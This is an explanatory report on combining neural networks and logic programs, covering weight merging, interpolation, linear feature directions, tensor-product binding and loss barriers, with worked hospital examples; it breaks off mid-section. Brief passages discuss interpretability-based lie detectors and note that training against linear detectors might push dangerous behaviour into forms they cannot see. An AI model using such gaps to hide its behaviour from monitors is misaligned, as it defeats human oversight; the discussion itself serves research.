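# How neural networks and logic programs combine learned behaviour

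## Behaviour stored as weights and behaviour stored as rules

Neural networks and logic programs are two ways for a computer to turn an input into a decision. A neural network stores its behaviour in a long list of numbers, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the outputs are right. A logic program stores its behaviour as facts and rules, usually written by people, from which a general-purpose reasoner draws conclusions. Nearly all current systems that write text or recognise images are neural networks. Logic programs do well where the rules are already written down. In the 1980s researchers turned a large part of the British Nationality Act into a logic program, and the Japanese system PROLEG holds about 2,500 rules and exceptions from the civil code and supreme court cases.

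Someone with two neural networks or two logic programs may want a single system that does the work of both. Combining networks in this way has become routine. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) estimates that roughly 30 per cent of the models on one public leaderboard of open language models were produced directly by merging, which means doing arithmetic on the weights of existing networks, with little or no further training. No such arithmetic exists for ordinary rules, and simply joining two rule sets can remove a conclusion that each set gave on its own. This difference may not show which kind of system is easier to steer or to trust.

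### What a neural network is

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers, using arithmetic fixed by its weights. The basic unit, a neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (which also counts as a weight), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A large network has billions of weights and many layers of neurons, with the outputs of each layer used as inputs to the next.

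One neuron is enough for a small decision. Suppose a hospital scores feverish patients for admission. Let *t* be the patient's temperature in degrees above 37 °C, and let *c* be 1 if a doctor has cleared the patient to go home and 0 otherwise:

score = 2*t* − 4*c* − 3

The weights are 2 for each degree above 37 °C, −4 for a doctor's clearance and −3 as a constant. The function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the resulting score into a probability of admission. A patient at 39 °C without a clearance scores 1, which gives a probability of 73 per cent. With a clearance, the same patient scores −3, which gives 5 per cent. A cleared patient at 41 °C also scores 1, because the extra two degrees of fever offset the clearance.

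In practice, training sets the weights. It starts from arbitrary values, runs the network on recorded cases and measures the error. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and moves every weight a little in that direction. Suppose that, according to the records, the hospital sent the uncleared 39 °C patient home. One training step, with a step size of 0.1 and the usual error measure for yes-or-no decisions, lowers the temperature weight from 2 to about 1.85 and the constant from −3 to about −3.07. The clearance weight does not change, because this patient had no clearance. The network's probability for this patient falls from 73 to 65 per cent.

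The correction also affects other patients. The output for someone at 38 °C drops from 27 to 23 per cent, although that case played no part in the step. This side effect, where a change made for one behaviour alters another, is called interference. It is inherent to storing behaviour as weights, because every case uses the same weights.

Fine-tuning uses the same procedure but starts from a base model instead of arbitrary weights. A base model is a network that has already had long and expensive training on broad data, and fine-tuning continues that training on a narrower task, such as writing code. This costs far less than training from scratch, so one base model often has many fine-tuned versions. Most merging in current practice combines models that share a base.

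A network's weights stay fixed while it is in use, but its activations change with each input. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for an input. In a language model, this list may contain thousands of numbers for each word or piece of a word. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes a model's internal state as "a long list of numbers" without a clear meaning. Weights and activations are both vectors that can be added and averaged, so discussions of networks easily shift from one to the other. However, averaging the weights of two networks makes a new network, while averaging two activations alters a single run of an existing one.

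### What a logic program is

Here is a similar hospital decision as a logic program:

```
reading(ana, high).
reading(ben, high).
cleared(ben).
fever(X) :- reading(X, high).
admit(X) :- fever(X), not cleared(X).
```

The lines about Ana and Ben are facts. The lines containing `:-`, which reads as "if", are rules. In the rules, the comma means "and", and X stands for any patient. A reasoner starts with the facts, applies each rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. From the readings it derives `fever(ana)` and `fever(ben)`. It then derives `admit(ana)`, because nothing in the program yields `cleared(ana)`, but it does not derive `admit(ben)`.

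Here `not` means "cannot be derived", which is called negation as failure. The program concludes `admit(ana)` because it contains no clearance for Ana, whether a doctor refused to clear her or a clerk forgot to enter the clearance. Once the clerk adds the fact `cleared(ana)`, the program no longer draws that conclusion. Reasoning in which new information can withdraw an old conclusion is called non-monotonic. Without `not`, extra facts and rules could only add conclusions. Rules that use `not` and refer to each other in a circle may also support several rival sets of conclusions, called stable models, or no such set.

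The two versions of the hospital give different results for the cleared patient at 41 °C. The neuron gives 73 per cent, while the rules give no admission at any temperature unless somebody adds another line, such as `admit(X) :- reading(X, extreme).` In this program, that line changes the outcome only for patients with extreme readings, whereas the training step also changed the result for the patient at 38 °C. But the rules need a sharp cutoff for high readings, so a tenth of a degree can determine whether a patient's reading counts as high.

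The difference that matters when combining the two is the form in which the behaviour is stored, not whether a person wrote it or an algorithm learned it. A person could write down the weights 2, −4 and −3 from experience, and some algorithms learn logic rules from examples.

### Chaining, merging and interpolating

"Combining" two systems can mean operations that have little in common, and much of the intuitive contrast between networks and programs comes from treating these operations as the same.

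Chaining uses the output of one step as the input of the next. In the hospital program, the admission rule already uses the fever rule's conclusion as a condition. A network that reads chest X-rays could likewise pass a number to the admission neuron without any change to either part. The later step needs only a correct input in a form it can use.

Merging combines two systems into one, usually so that it can do both jobs. Crisostomi gives the example of merging a model that can code with a model that can speak Japanese to get a model that codes in Japanese. An ensemble instead keeps both models and pools their answers. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that an ensemble has to run every member each time, while a merged model needs no more computation than any one of its sources. The obvious way to merge logic programs is to put all their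 lines into one file, but the resulting program may not still do both jobs.

Interpolating means going part of the way from one system to the other. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weight lists of two networks of the same shape, the points between them are

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, with λ between 0 and 1.

Suppose a second, more lenient hospital scores patients by *t* − 2*c* − 2. Its neuron gives the uncleared 39 °C patient 50 per cent, compared with 73 per cent at the first hospital. The blended neuron gives 68 per cent at λ = 0.25 and 62 per cent at λ = 0.5. Raising λ moves the blended neuron from the first hospital's admission policy towards the second's.

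Interpolation and merging are easily confused because the most common ways of merging networks use the same arithmetic as interpolation, though the aims differ. A midpoint between two networks that was half as good at coding and half as good at Japanese would be an acceptable interpolation but a failed merge. Crisostomi describes the ideal merge using two image classifiers, one trained on handwritten digits and the other on small photographs. The merged model should handle both collections without performing worse on either. A claim that networks "can be averaged" may therefore mean that behaviour can be adjusted gradually between two networks, or that one network can hold both skills in full, and evidence for the first does not establish the second.

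### The contrast as an argument

People who study merging, the internal workings of networks, and symbolic AI each hold parts of the following argument. None of the writers cited puts it in this form; this report reconstructs it so that each step can be tested separately.

- Premise 1: The weights of networks of the same shape form a vector space, so every average of two such networks is itself a network.
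- Premise 2: In useful cases the average also behaves well.
- Premise 3: Logic programs have no such in-between.
- Conclusion 1: Networks are easier to adjust by degrees.
- Conclusion 2: Programs give better grounds for trusting an output.

Premise 1 is true by construction. Two networks with the same layers and connections each have a list of *d* weights, so one can average the lists, load the result into the same architecture and run it. This doesn't guarantee that the averaged network is useful. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the main reason, which is that many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights without changing any output.

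By premise 1, the average of two networks exists, but it can be useless even when the two networks behave identically. Let *x* be a patient's temperature in °C minus 37, and suppose a network should output how far the temperature is from normal in either direction. One neuron computes max(0, *x*), the other computes max(0, −*x*), and the network outputs their sum, which is 2 at both 39 °C and 35 °C. A second network with the same two neurons in the opposite order gives the same output for every patient. When the two networks' weights are averaged, each neuron multiplies *x* by the mean of 1 and −1, which is 0. The averaged network therefore outputs 0 for every patient, including one with hypothermia.

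The argument therefore depends on premise 2, the claim that the average behaves well in useful cases, which has to be tested by experiment. Song and Zheng call a shared pretrained starting point the single most important factor for language models: fine-tuned versions of one base model often average well, while plain averages of independently trained networks typically fail catastrophically. The two-neuron example fits this, since descendants of one base model mostly inherit the same ordering of neurons. A defender of the argument should acknowledge that the useful cases largely involve models descended from the same base model.

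The arithmetic mean may not be the right way to combine networks. *On Defining Neural Averaging* (Lee and Ngo, 2025) frames averaging as the problem of building one network from several trained on separate portions of the data, using only their final weights. Its method treats the differences between models as if they were training signals and updates the weights accordingly, with plain weight averaging as a special case. In the paper's experiments, the broader method beat both the plain average and the individual models, especially on data unlike the training data. If that result holds up more widely, the midpoint is one candidate among many, and the vector space matters mainly because it can be searched for others.

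Premise 3, that programs have no in-between, looks obvious for plain rules. Suppose one hospital admits patients with `fever(X), not cleared(X)` and another admits them with `fever(X), over_65(X)`. A program containing both rules admits everyone who meets either policy, while a single rule with all the conditions admits only those who meet both. Both are good ways to merge the policies, but neither gives a policy 30 per cent of the way from one hospital's to the other's, and no operation takes 0.3 of a rule.

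Some rule-based systems can also vary by degrees. A rule can contain a temperature threshold, which can be raised gradually from 38.0 to 38.5. The early medical expert system MYCIN, which had about 450 rules, used certainty factors to handle uncertain evidence. Some later forms of logic programming attach a degree of confidence to every rule and carry it through the derivation. But a program can vary by degrees only where its author included a number, whereas a network can do so throughout.

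Even with that repair, the premises do not fully support the conclusions. For networks to be easier to adjust by degrees, intermediate networks must exist and work, and moving between them must also change the intended behaviour while leaving most other behaviour alone, which interference may prevent. The conclusion about trust does not follow from the premises at all, because whether a system can be averaged does not directly affect whether its output deserves belief. That conclusion depends on the separate fact that a reader can check the derivation of every conclusion of a logic program line by line, whereas a network's output comes only with the many multiplications that produced it. Even a derivation can show only that Ana's admission follows from the rules and the recorded facts, not that the clerk remembered to enter her clearance.

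### How Millidge and Chollet put it

Two essays from 2023 give related views, one of them far more hopeful about networks than the argument above.

Beren Millidge (2023), in *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, proposes that the features a network represents behave almost like directions in a vector space, which one could amplify, remove or mix. He calls the post pretty speculative and offers circumstantial evidence. Moving in a straight line through the internal space of an image generator adds sunglasses or long hair to a face. People mix small add-on sets of fine-tuned weights and get roughly what they expect. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point can be merged, and erasing a linear subspace often removes a specific concept. He writes that near-linear representations would be "a best case scenario for both interpretability and control". He suggests several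 possible causes, including that linear functions are easier to learn.

If Millidge is right, conclusion 1 becomes much stronger and conclusion 2 much weaker. An engineer could use the same directions to strengthen a feature and to measure it, and Millidge imagines building internal lie detectors this way. He criticises the habit of treating networks as inscrutable and hoping to contain them. On his view, the material that is easy to adjust may also be fairly readable, and the supposed trade-off between control and trust would largely disappear.

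One of Millidge's readers called the evidence a non sequitur and proposed testing whether the output for a sum of two inputs equals the sum of their outputs. Millidge answered that the mapping from input to output is clearly not linear. He means the space between a non-linear encoder and a non-linear decoder, where adding and scaling mostly work. He put the feature representations at perhaps 90 per cent linear but called the figure completely uncalibrated. Another reader pointed to research in which non-linear methods recovered concept information from a model after an attempt to erase it, and to language models that classify by different mechanisms and have no low-error path between them. Millidge himself raises the most worrying possibility, that researchers find linear features because those are the ones they know how to look for. That would weaken the case for trusting a model more than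 the case for controlling it, since adjusting a linear feature can work well enough even if something else in the model goes unmeasured.

His list also mixes evidence about activations with evidence about weights. Adding sunglasses to a face changes activations within one network, whereas merging two fine-tuned models combines the weights of separate networks, so success at one does not show that the other works.

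François Chollet's essay *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023) draws the contrast with programs more explicitly. Chollet, who created the Keras library for neural networks, begins with word vectors from 2013, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen". He suggests that a large language model stores far more complicated transformations of the same kind, such as rewriting a poem in the style of Shakespeare. He calls these "vector programs" and contrasts them with ordinary Python programs, which process data through symbolic statements one step at a time. A prompt works as a query to this store. Because the store is continuous, a slightly different wording retrieves a program that behaves slightly differently, and he concludes that finding a good prompt is a matter of search.

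According to Chollet, a user can get more out of a continuous store than training put in, but some of what comes out is inaccurate or meaningless. In his account, interpolation produces both generalisation and hallucination, the fluent false statements for which language models are known. This is evidence against reading premise 2 to mean that every point on a smooth path between two good points is also good. If he is right, the property that makes a network adjustable is also one source of its errors, which connects the two conclusions in a way the argument alone does not.

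He offers the picture as a mental model and recommends using others alongside it. The picture describes movement inside a single trained model, so it does not show that averaging two models will work. Chollet mentions step-by-step code only as a contrast and Millidge does not discuss it, so neither supports the claim that logic programs have nothing in between them.

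## Adding vectors inside one network, and what a sum leaves out

The word arithmetic in Chollet's essay goes back to 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues examined the vectors that a neural network had learned for words. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", so subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Training on text had produced this direction for gender without anyone building it into the network.

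The result was less reliable than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one popular set of word vectors scored 75 per cent on an early analogy test and below 30 per cent on a larger one. Mikolov's test also removed the question's own words from the possible answers, which made the test easier. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, kept those words in when they ran similar tests on newer networks.

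### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers have since extended the idea from single words to the activations of whole texts. A feature, in this literature, is any property of the input that one might want to measure or change, such as positive sentiment or being a question. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the strength of the feature corresponds to a length along that direction. In symbols, an activation *x* is a sum

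*x* = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*v*ₘ

where *v*₁ is a vector of length 1 for the first feature, *a*₁ is the strength of that feature in the current text, and so on for all *m* features. For any given text most of the strengths are zero.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent all their features linearly, from a weak version, that they represent some features linearly. A counterexample can refute the strong version, but nothing can refute the weak one, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question. The survey therefore proposes that every claim of linearity should specify a model, a layer, a feature and a set of test inputs. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations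 they count as the same.

Whether researchers find a linear representation can depend on which feature they look for. In a study that the survey describes, researchers trained a small language model on moves from the board game Othello, then used linear probes to look for the state of the board in its activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, fitted to predict a feature. Probes for "black piece" and "white piece" had an accuracy of 62 to 75 per cent, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 per cent in the same model. Researchers who tested only the colours would have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

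A successful probe also does not show whether the rest of the network uses the information it found. To test this, researchers change the activation along the direction the probe found and observe the output. When researchers at Anthropic amplified a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model wrote more about the bridge. Steering vectors work on the same principle.

### More features than dimensions

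A layer with 4,096 activations has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and writing text seems to require many more features. A network can represent more features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is usually called superposition.

To read a feature back, one takes the inner product of the activation with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

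⟨*x*, *v*₁⟩ = *a*₁ + *a*₂⟨*v*₂, *v*₁⟩ + *a*₃⟨*v*₃, *v*₁⟩ + …

The term *a*₁ is the correct answer and everything after it is error. If the directions are perpendicular, the error is zero. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/64 in size, which is one divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. If 16 other features were present at strength 1 and all their errors had the same sign, the total error would be 0.25. Usually the positive and negative errors mostly cancel, leaving about 0.06, so a feature that is either absent (0) or present (1) is still easy to read.

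The same small overlaps cause interference when someone changes an activation. Adding 10 units of one feature shifts the reading of an unrelated feature by about 10/64, or 0.16, and adding 100 units would shift it by about 1.6.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many dimensions this requires. Let *m* be the number of features and *k* the largest number present at once. If every overlap is smaller than ε/*k*, the *k* errors add up to less than ε, and random directions achieve this once there are around *k*² log *m* dimensions. The paper also proves that no linear scheme can do much better. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but doubling the number present at once roughly quadruples the dimensions needed. Features stored linearly need fewer dimensions, about *k* log(*m*/*k*), if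 they don't also have to be read linearly.

In one of the paper's examples, the directions for "cat" and "happy" can overlap heavily and still be read perfectly, although features are commonly pictured as perpendicular arrows. This works if one measures "cat" along a line perpendicular to "happy", and "happy" along a line perpendicular to "cat". The direction for adding a feature then differs from the direction for measuring it, which matters for Millidge's hope of using the same directions for control and for lie detection.

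### Who bites whom

Addition ignores order, so the sum dog + bites + man is the same vector whether the dog bites the man or the man bites the dog. In a logic program, the facts `bites(dog, man).` and `bites(man, dog).` differ in the order of their arguments, and a rule can use that difference directly. Order also matters in subtraction. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that 4 − 7 is not 7 − 4, and that a network that does arithmetic must distinguish them.

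The simplest fix is to give each combination its own direction, one for dog-as-biter and another for dog-as-bitten. The two sentences then have different sums. But the network now needs as many directions as there are words multiplied by positions, and the two dog directions have nothing in common, so whatever the network learned about dogs that bite would not carry over to dogs that get bitten.

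In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used this difficulty to argue that the mind cannot be a neural network of the kind popular at the time.

1. Thought is systematic. No one can think that John loves the girl and yet be unable to think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no coincidence and needs an explanation. The best one is that both thoughts contain the same parts, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged.
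3. Representations in a neural network have no parts in this sense. They are sets of active units, joined by stronger or weaker connections, and a unit that stands for "John loves the girl" does not contain one that stands for John.
4. It is therefore possible to build a network that can represent one of the two thoughts and not the other, and nothing about networks as such explains why minds are never like that.

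Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks fail as a theory of thought. Their one concession was that a network might contain proper parts, but they argued that it would then merely be the hardware on which a symbol system runs.

The argument is about explanation, so showing one network that happens to handle both sentences does not answer it. A logic program has the property by construction, because any program whose language contains the first fact can also contain the second. A defender of networks has to show something comparable for vectors. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) mentions "many, many responses". One family of them denies the third step by specifying how a vector could have parts.

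### Binding by multiplication

The best-known member of that family is the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky published in 1990. It gives a vector to each word, called a filler, and to each position in the sentence, called a role. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector and arranges the products in a grid, the outer product. The sum of the grids represents the sentence.

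Take dog = (2, 1) and man = (1, 3), with the roles agent = (0.6, 0.8) and patient = (0.8, −0.6). Both role vectors have length 1 and their inner product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so they are orthonormal. The verb would get a role of its own; it is the same in both sentences, and leaving it out keeps the numbers small. For "dog bites man":

```
dog ⊗ agent       man ⊗ patient       sum
1.2    1.6        0.8   −0.6          2.0    1.0
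0.6    0.8        2.4   −1.8          3.0   −1.0
```

The inner product of each row of the sum with the agent vector shows who bites. The first row gives 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2, and the second gives 3.0 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.8 = 1. The result, (2, 1), is exactly the vector for "dog". The same calculation with the patient vector gives (1, 3), the vector for "man". For "man bites dog" the grid has rows (2.2, −0.4) and (2.6, 1.8), so the two sentences no longer have the same representation.

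Recovery is exact because the unwanted word is multiplied by the inner product of the two roles, which is zero. If the patient role were (1, 0) instead, its inner product with the agent role would be 0.6, and reading with the agent role would return dog + 0.6 × man, or (2.6, 2.8). Reading with (0, 1.25) would still recover dog exactly, because that vector's inner product is 1 with the agent role and 0 with the new patient role. More generally, Zhang and McCoy state that such reading vectors exist whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

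Smolensky's construction supplies the parts that the third step of the argument said were missing. The same dog vector goes into both sentences, and the same operation retrieves it from either. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the network does not really contain these parts. They argued that only the summed numbers exist in the network, so only those numbers can cause anything, and an observer computes the dog vector afterwards. Experiments can test whether the parts make a causal difference, and there is now some evidence on this for trained language models.

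Averaging the grids for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" interpolates halfway between them and gives another valid grid, with rows (2.1, 0.3) and (2.8, 0.4). Querying this grid for either the agent or the patient gives (1.5, 2), the midpoint of dog and man. Averaging therefore removes exactly the information that binding added about who bites whom.

The grid also gets large. If each word is a vector of 1,000 numbers and there are 20 roles, a sentence needs 20,000 numbers. That is several times the size of an activation in the language models that McCoy and colleagues studied, where the largest activation has 5,376 numbers. Nesting increases the size further. In "Ann thinks that the dog bites the man", the whole grid for "the dog bites the man" becomes a filler, and binding it to a role multiplies its size by the length of a role vector again.

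Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the 1990s, keep the vector length fixed. They use role and filler vectors of equal length and add up the entries of the outer product along its diagonals, wrapping round at the edges. Binding (1, 2, 0) to (3, 0, 1) produces nine products, which are added in groups to give (5, 6, 1). A similar operation with the role vector returns the word vector with noise added, so recovery is no longer exact, much as in superposition. The program then compares the noisy result with a list of known word vectors and picks the nearest. This works well for long random vectors when the sentence contains few bindings, but the noise grows with each binding added.

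### How trained models bind

Nobody designs tensor products into today's language models, so whether they arise in training is an open question. Wattenberg and Viégas surveyed the evidence in 2024 and called it mixed. A study of CLIP, a model that relates images to captions, had mostly failed to find such structures, while work on small recurrent networks had found signs of them.

Wattenberg and Viégas consider another mechanism more natural for the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. Its attention layers copy information from earlier words to later ones, multiplying it by a matrix on the way. A representation of the form *r* = *Ax* + *By*, with two different matrices, keeps the pair (*x*, *y*) distinct from (*y*, *x*) and needs no extra dimensions. The drawback is duplicate directions for the same kind of content. If *v* is the direction for toxic content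 in the current word, *Av* may be the direction for toxic content in the word before, and a probe could find one when the output depends mainly on the other. They conjecture that this is one reason the best vector for predicting a behaviour is often not the best one for changing it.

*Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets attention layers as a soft kind of role–filler binding. According to the paper, this comparison holds only if the vectors that act as roles are nearly perpendicular and each word draws on only a few others.

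McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, ran the most direct test. They assumed that a network's activations are tensor products passed through one fixed linear transformation, which compresses a large grid into a shorter vector. They fitted the word vectors, role vectors and transformation so that the formula reproduced the activations as closely as possible. They then replaced the real activations with the formula's output and checked whether the rest of the network still produced the right answer.

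They started with small networks that reverse a list of letters. With roles that record each letter's position from both ends, the formula preserved at least 99.98 per cent of the answers in each of ten networks. With a single role for all letters, which amounts to a plain sum, it did badly because it left out the order that these networks had kept for their task. The plain sum did well on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant.

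The larger experiment used GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on six tasks covering arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and grammatical transformations. The team replaced the activations for the variable part of the input at every layer. With roles tailored to each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

These replacements do not yet answer Fodor and McLaughlin, since a formula could reproduce the whole even if its parts had no causal role. The team therefore edited single parts. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as object adjective and added the one for "polite" as subject adjective. GPT-OSS then mostly behaved as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved an adjective this way succeeded 98 per cent of the time, and the average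 over 31 types of edit was 90 per cent. If removing a part changes behaviour as predicted, that part has a causal role on any ordinary understanding of the term.

Another experiment tests whether the networks rely on the easy fix of giving each combination its own separate direction. The team fitted the formula without any list that had, for example, the letter C in third place, and then tried it on lists that did. If C in third place were stored as a unit unrelated to C elsewhere, the fitted formula could not predict it, and for a list with three such unseen combinations the best possible strategy would be right one time in six. The formula did considerably better than that in nearly all the small networks, and also for language models' activations after lists and sentences. This is the sharing of parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, but it concerns how the networks store information,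 and their behaviour on new combinations has to be tested separately.

The researchers chose the roles themselves and generated the sentences from templates. In the activation that seven language models compute at the full stop of a varied sentence, roles based on word order fitted better than grammatical ones, so that activation may be more a record of the word sequence than an analysis of it. Zhang and McCoy fitted a similar formula to simple sentences. It accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation in models built to represent sentences, but for ordinary language models they could show only that it accounted for at least a little over 60 per cent.

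McCoy and colleagues also trained separate networks to reconstruct a sentence from its full-stop activation. For varied sentences, these networks did better, often by a large margin, when given the formula's clean version of the activation instead of the real one. The team concludes that the models implement the structure imperfectly. If so, the symbols are present only approximately, and "merely the hardware for a symbol system" doesn't quite describe the models.

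Even retrieving a bound word can involve several mechanisms at once. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asked what Tim loves. They then ran the model on a second list, in which Ann comes second and loves pie, and asked what Ann loves. They copied the activation at the end of that run into the original run. If the activation carries a position, the model should answer "jam", from the second entry in the original list. If it carries the name Ann, the model should answer "ale", and if it carries a pointer to the answer itself, "pie".

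The model used position, the name and the pointer to find the answer. In lists of 20 entries, position controlled the answer at the beginning and the end, but accounted for only about a fifth of the behaviour in the middle, where neighbouring positions blurred together. The name and the pointer partly made up for this. A formula that combined all three matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect, against 0.44 for position alone. The pattern held across nine models with between 2 and 72 billion weights. A logic program looks up `loves(tim, X)` in the same way wherever the fact appears in the file, so the models' reliance on position makes them differ from logic programs in more than notation.

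In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) could read who does what to whom from a model's full activation, but not from the part that corresponds to vocabulary words. Someone monitoring a model by listing its active concepts could therefore miss the relations between them altogether.

Zhang and McCoy show how this fits with word arithmetic. Let ⟨2 1 7⟩ be a network's activation after that sequence. If activations are tensor products, ⟨2 5 7⟩ − ⟨2 1 7⟩ leaves only the replacement of 1 by 5 in second place, so adding this difference to ⟨3 1 0⟩ must give ⟨3 5 0⟩. In their small networks, the sequence whose activation was nearest to the result was the correct one 99.2 per cent of the time. Addition therefore works on structured content, provided the added vector belongs to a particular role.

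### Features that are not single directions

Binding concerns how features combine, but some features can't be described by one direction and one length even on their own. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists language models that arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, and others that place numbers on a spiral when adding. A recurrent network stored the position of a word in concentric layers.

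Such shapes limit interpolation. If the months sit evenly round a circle, the midpoint between January and March points towards February, but the midpoint between January and July is the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any month. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a related failure. When the researchers combined the separate curves for two parameters, the result did not match the activations that the model produced for the two together.

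Researchers disagree about how strongly circles count against the hypothesis. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that circles can arise when a network compresses correlated features that each started with a single direction. It also allows that some features may be real exceptions because they encode a value, such as a coordinate. Lengthening the vector for such a feature would change the value rather than give more of the same feature.

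Recent overviews make only modest claims for linearity. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformers, but accepts that directions approximate many features well over a useful range. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings. The approximation is good enough for many gradual adjustments, but it does not justify assuming that any given point between two activations is meaningful.

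### Why so much of it looks linear

In *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, Millidge attributes the pattern partly to the training procedure. Gradient descent (training by small corrections) works poorly on strongly non-linear functions, and the non-linear steps in common networks are close to linear. A large network contains a huge number of overlapping subsets of weights, and he has since suggested that the problem may happen to look smooth and nearly linear in a few of them. Training would make progress in those subsets and almost none elsewhere, so the finished network would consist mainly of solutions that gradient descent could find. Linearity would then result from the training method rather than from language or the world. Millidge regards this as highly speculative, and its predictions are hard to distinguish from those of other accounts.

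A reader of his post argued from superposition that linear storage works better when many features share the same space. Overlapping features add a small error to every reading. If that error is 0.1, a linear reading is off by 0.1 whether the feature's strength is 1 or 10. If the network used the square of the strength instead, the error would be 0.21 at strength 1 and 2.01 at strength 10. The reader suspected that a general proof exists but did not have one.

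Lee and colleagues describe proofs that the usual training objective also encourages linear structure in the last layer. But experiments mostly find the clearest linear features in the middle layers, and most of the non-linear arrangements in the survey come from the last layer. How often things appear together in the training text also seems to matter. In the models tested, the relation between countries and their capitals, which often appear together, is linear, while the relation between companies and their chief executives, which rarely appear together, is not. No explanation so far predicts which features will be linear in which layer.

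The evidence is mixed on Millidge's own worry that researchers notice only what linear tools detect. The Othello study's first linear probes missed a linear feature because they tested for the wrong property, so a failed linear search is weak evidence for non-linearity. But researchers found the circles and spirals only when they looked for them, and the survey lists many more papers that assume linearity to justify a method than papers that test it.

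Replacing all of a network's activations with ones computed from the fitted formula is a better check than probing, because the network then loses whatever the formula misses. If GPT-OSS had relied heavily on features outside the formula, its answers in McCoy and colleagues' experiments should have collapsed, but they did not. This makes the suspicion that researchers see only what they look for much weaker for those six tasks. However, the tasks were chosen because their structure is known in advance, which is not true of deception or bad intent.

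Millidge adds a reason why the suspicion could become more justified over time. Training models until linear detectors stop raising alarms may remove the dangerous behaviour, or it may leave it in a non-linear form that the detectors cannot pick up.

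## When two neural networks can be averaged

To find out whether the networks on the line between two others, θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, work well, researchers measure the loss L, the average error on a set of test cases. The loss barrier is the furthest the loss rises above a straight line drawn between its values at the two ends:

barrier = max over λ of [ L(θ(λ)) − (1 − λ)L(θ_A) − λL(θ_B) ]

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) call two networks linearly mode connected when the barrier on the straight line between them is about zero. A "mode" here is a low-loss setting of the weights that training has found. Other researchers have joined separately trained networks by curved paths along which the loss hardly rises. Those results don't show that averaging is safe, because an average of the weights lies on the straight line.

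The two small networks that measure how far a patient's temperature is from 37 °C, and whose average outputs 0 for everyone, show how a barrier arises. Network A has the weights (1, −1), and network B has (−1, 1). At a point λ on the line, the first weight is (1 − λ) − λ = 1 − 2λ and the second is −(1 − 2λ). With *x* for the temperature minus 37 and ReLU(*z*) for max(0, *z*), the network there computes

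ReLU((1 − 2λ)*x*) + ReLU(−(1 − 2λ)*x*) = |1 − 2λ| · |*x*|

For a patient two degrees from normal, the output is 2 at λ = 0, 1.6 at λ = 0.1, 1 at λ = 0.25 and 0 at the midpoint, then rises back to 2 at λ = 1. If the loss is the squared error, its values at the first four points are 0, 0.16, 1 and 4, so the barrier is 4. No network strictly between the two hospitals' networks implements the policy they share.

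Barriers between real language models can be just as severe. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) averaged two versions of Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. One was trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words (or pieces of words) that would leave a model as uncertain as it is. Each model alone had a perplexity of about 17.7, and their average had one of about 1,760. The loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so the barrier is 7.47 − 2.87 = 4.60.

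### Putting the neurons in the same order

In the temperature example, swapping B's two neurons before averaging removes the barrier. B still computes the same function, but its weights now equal A's.

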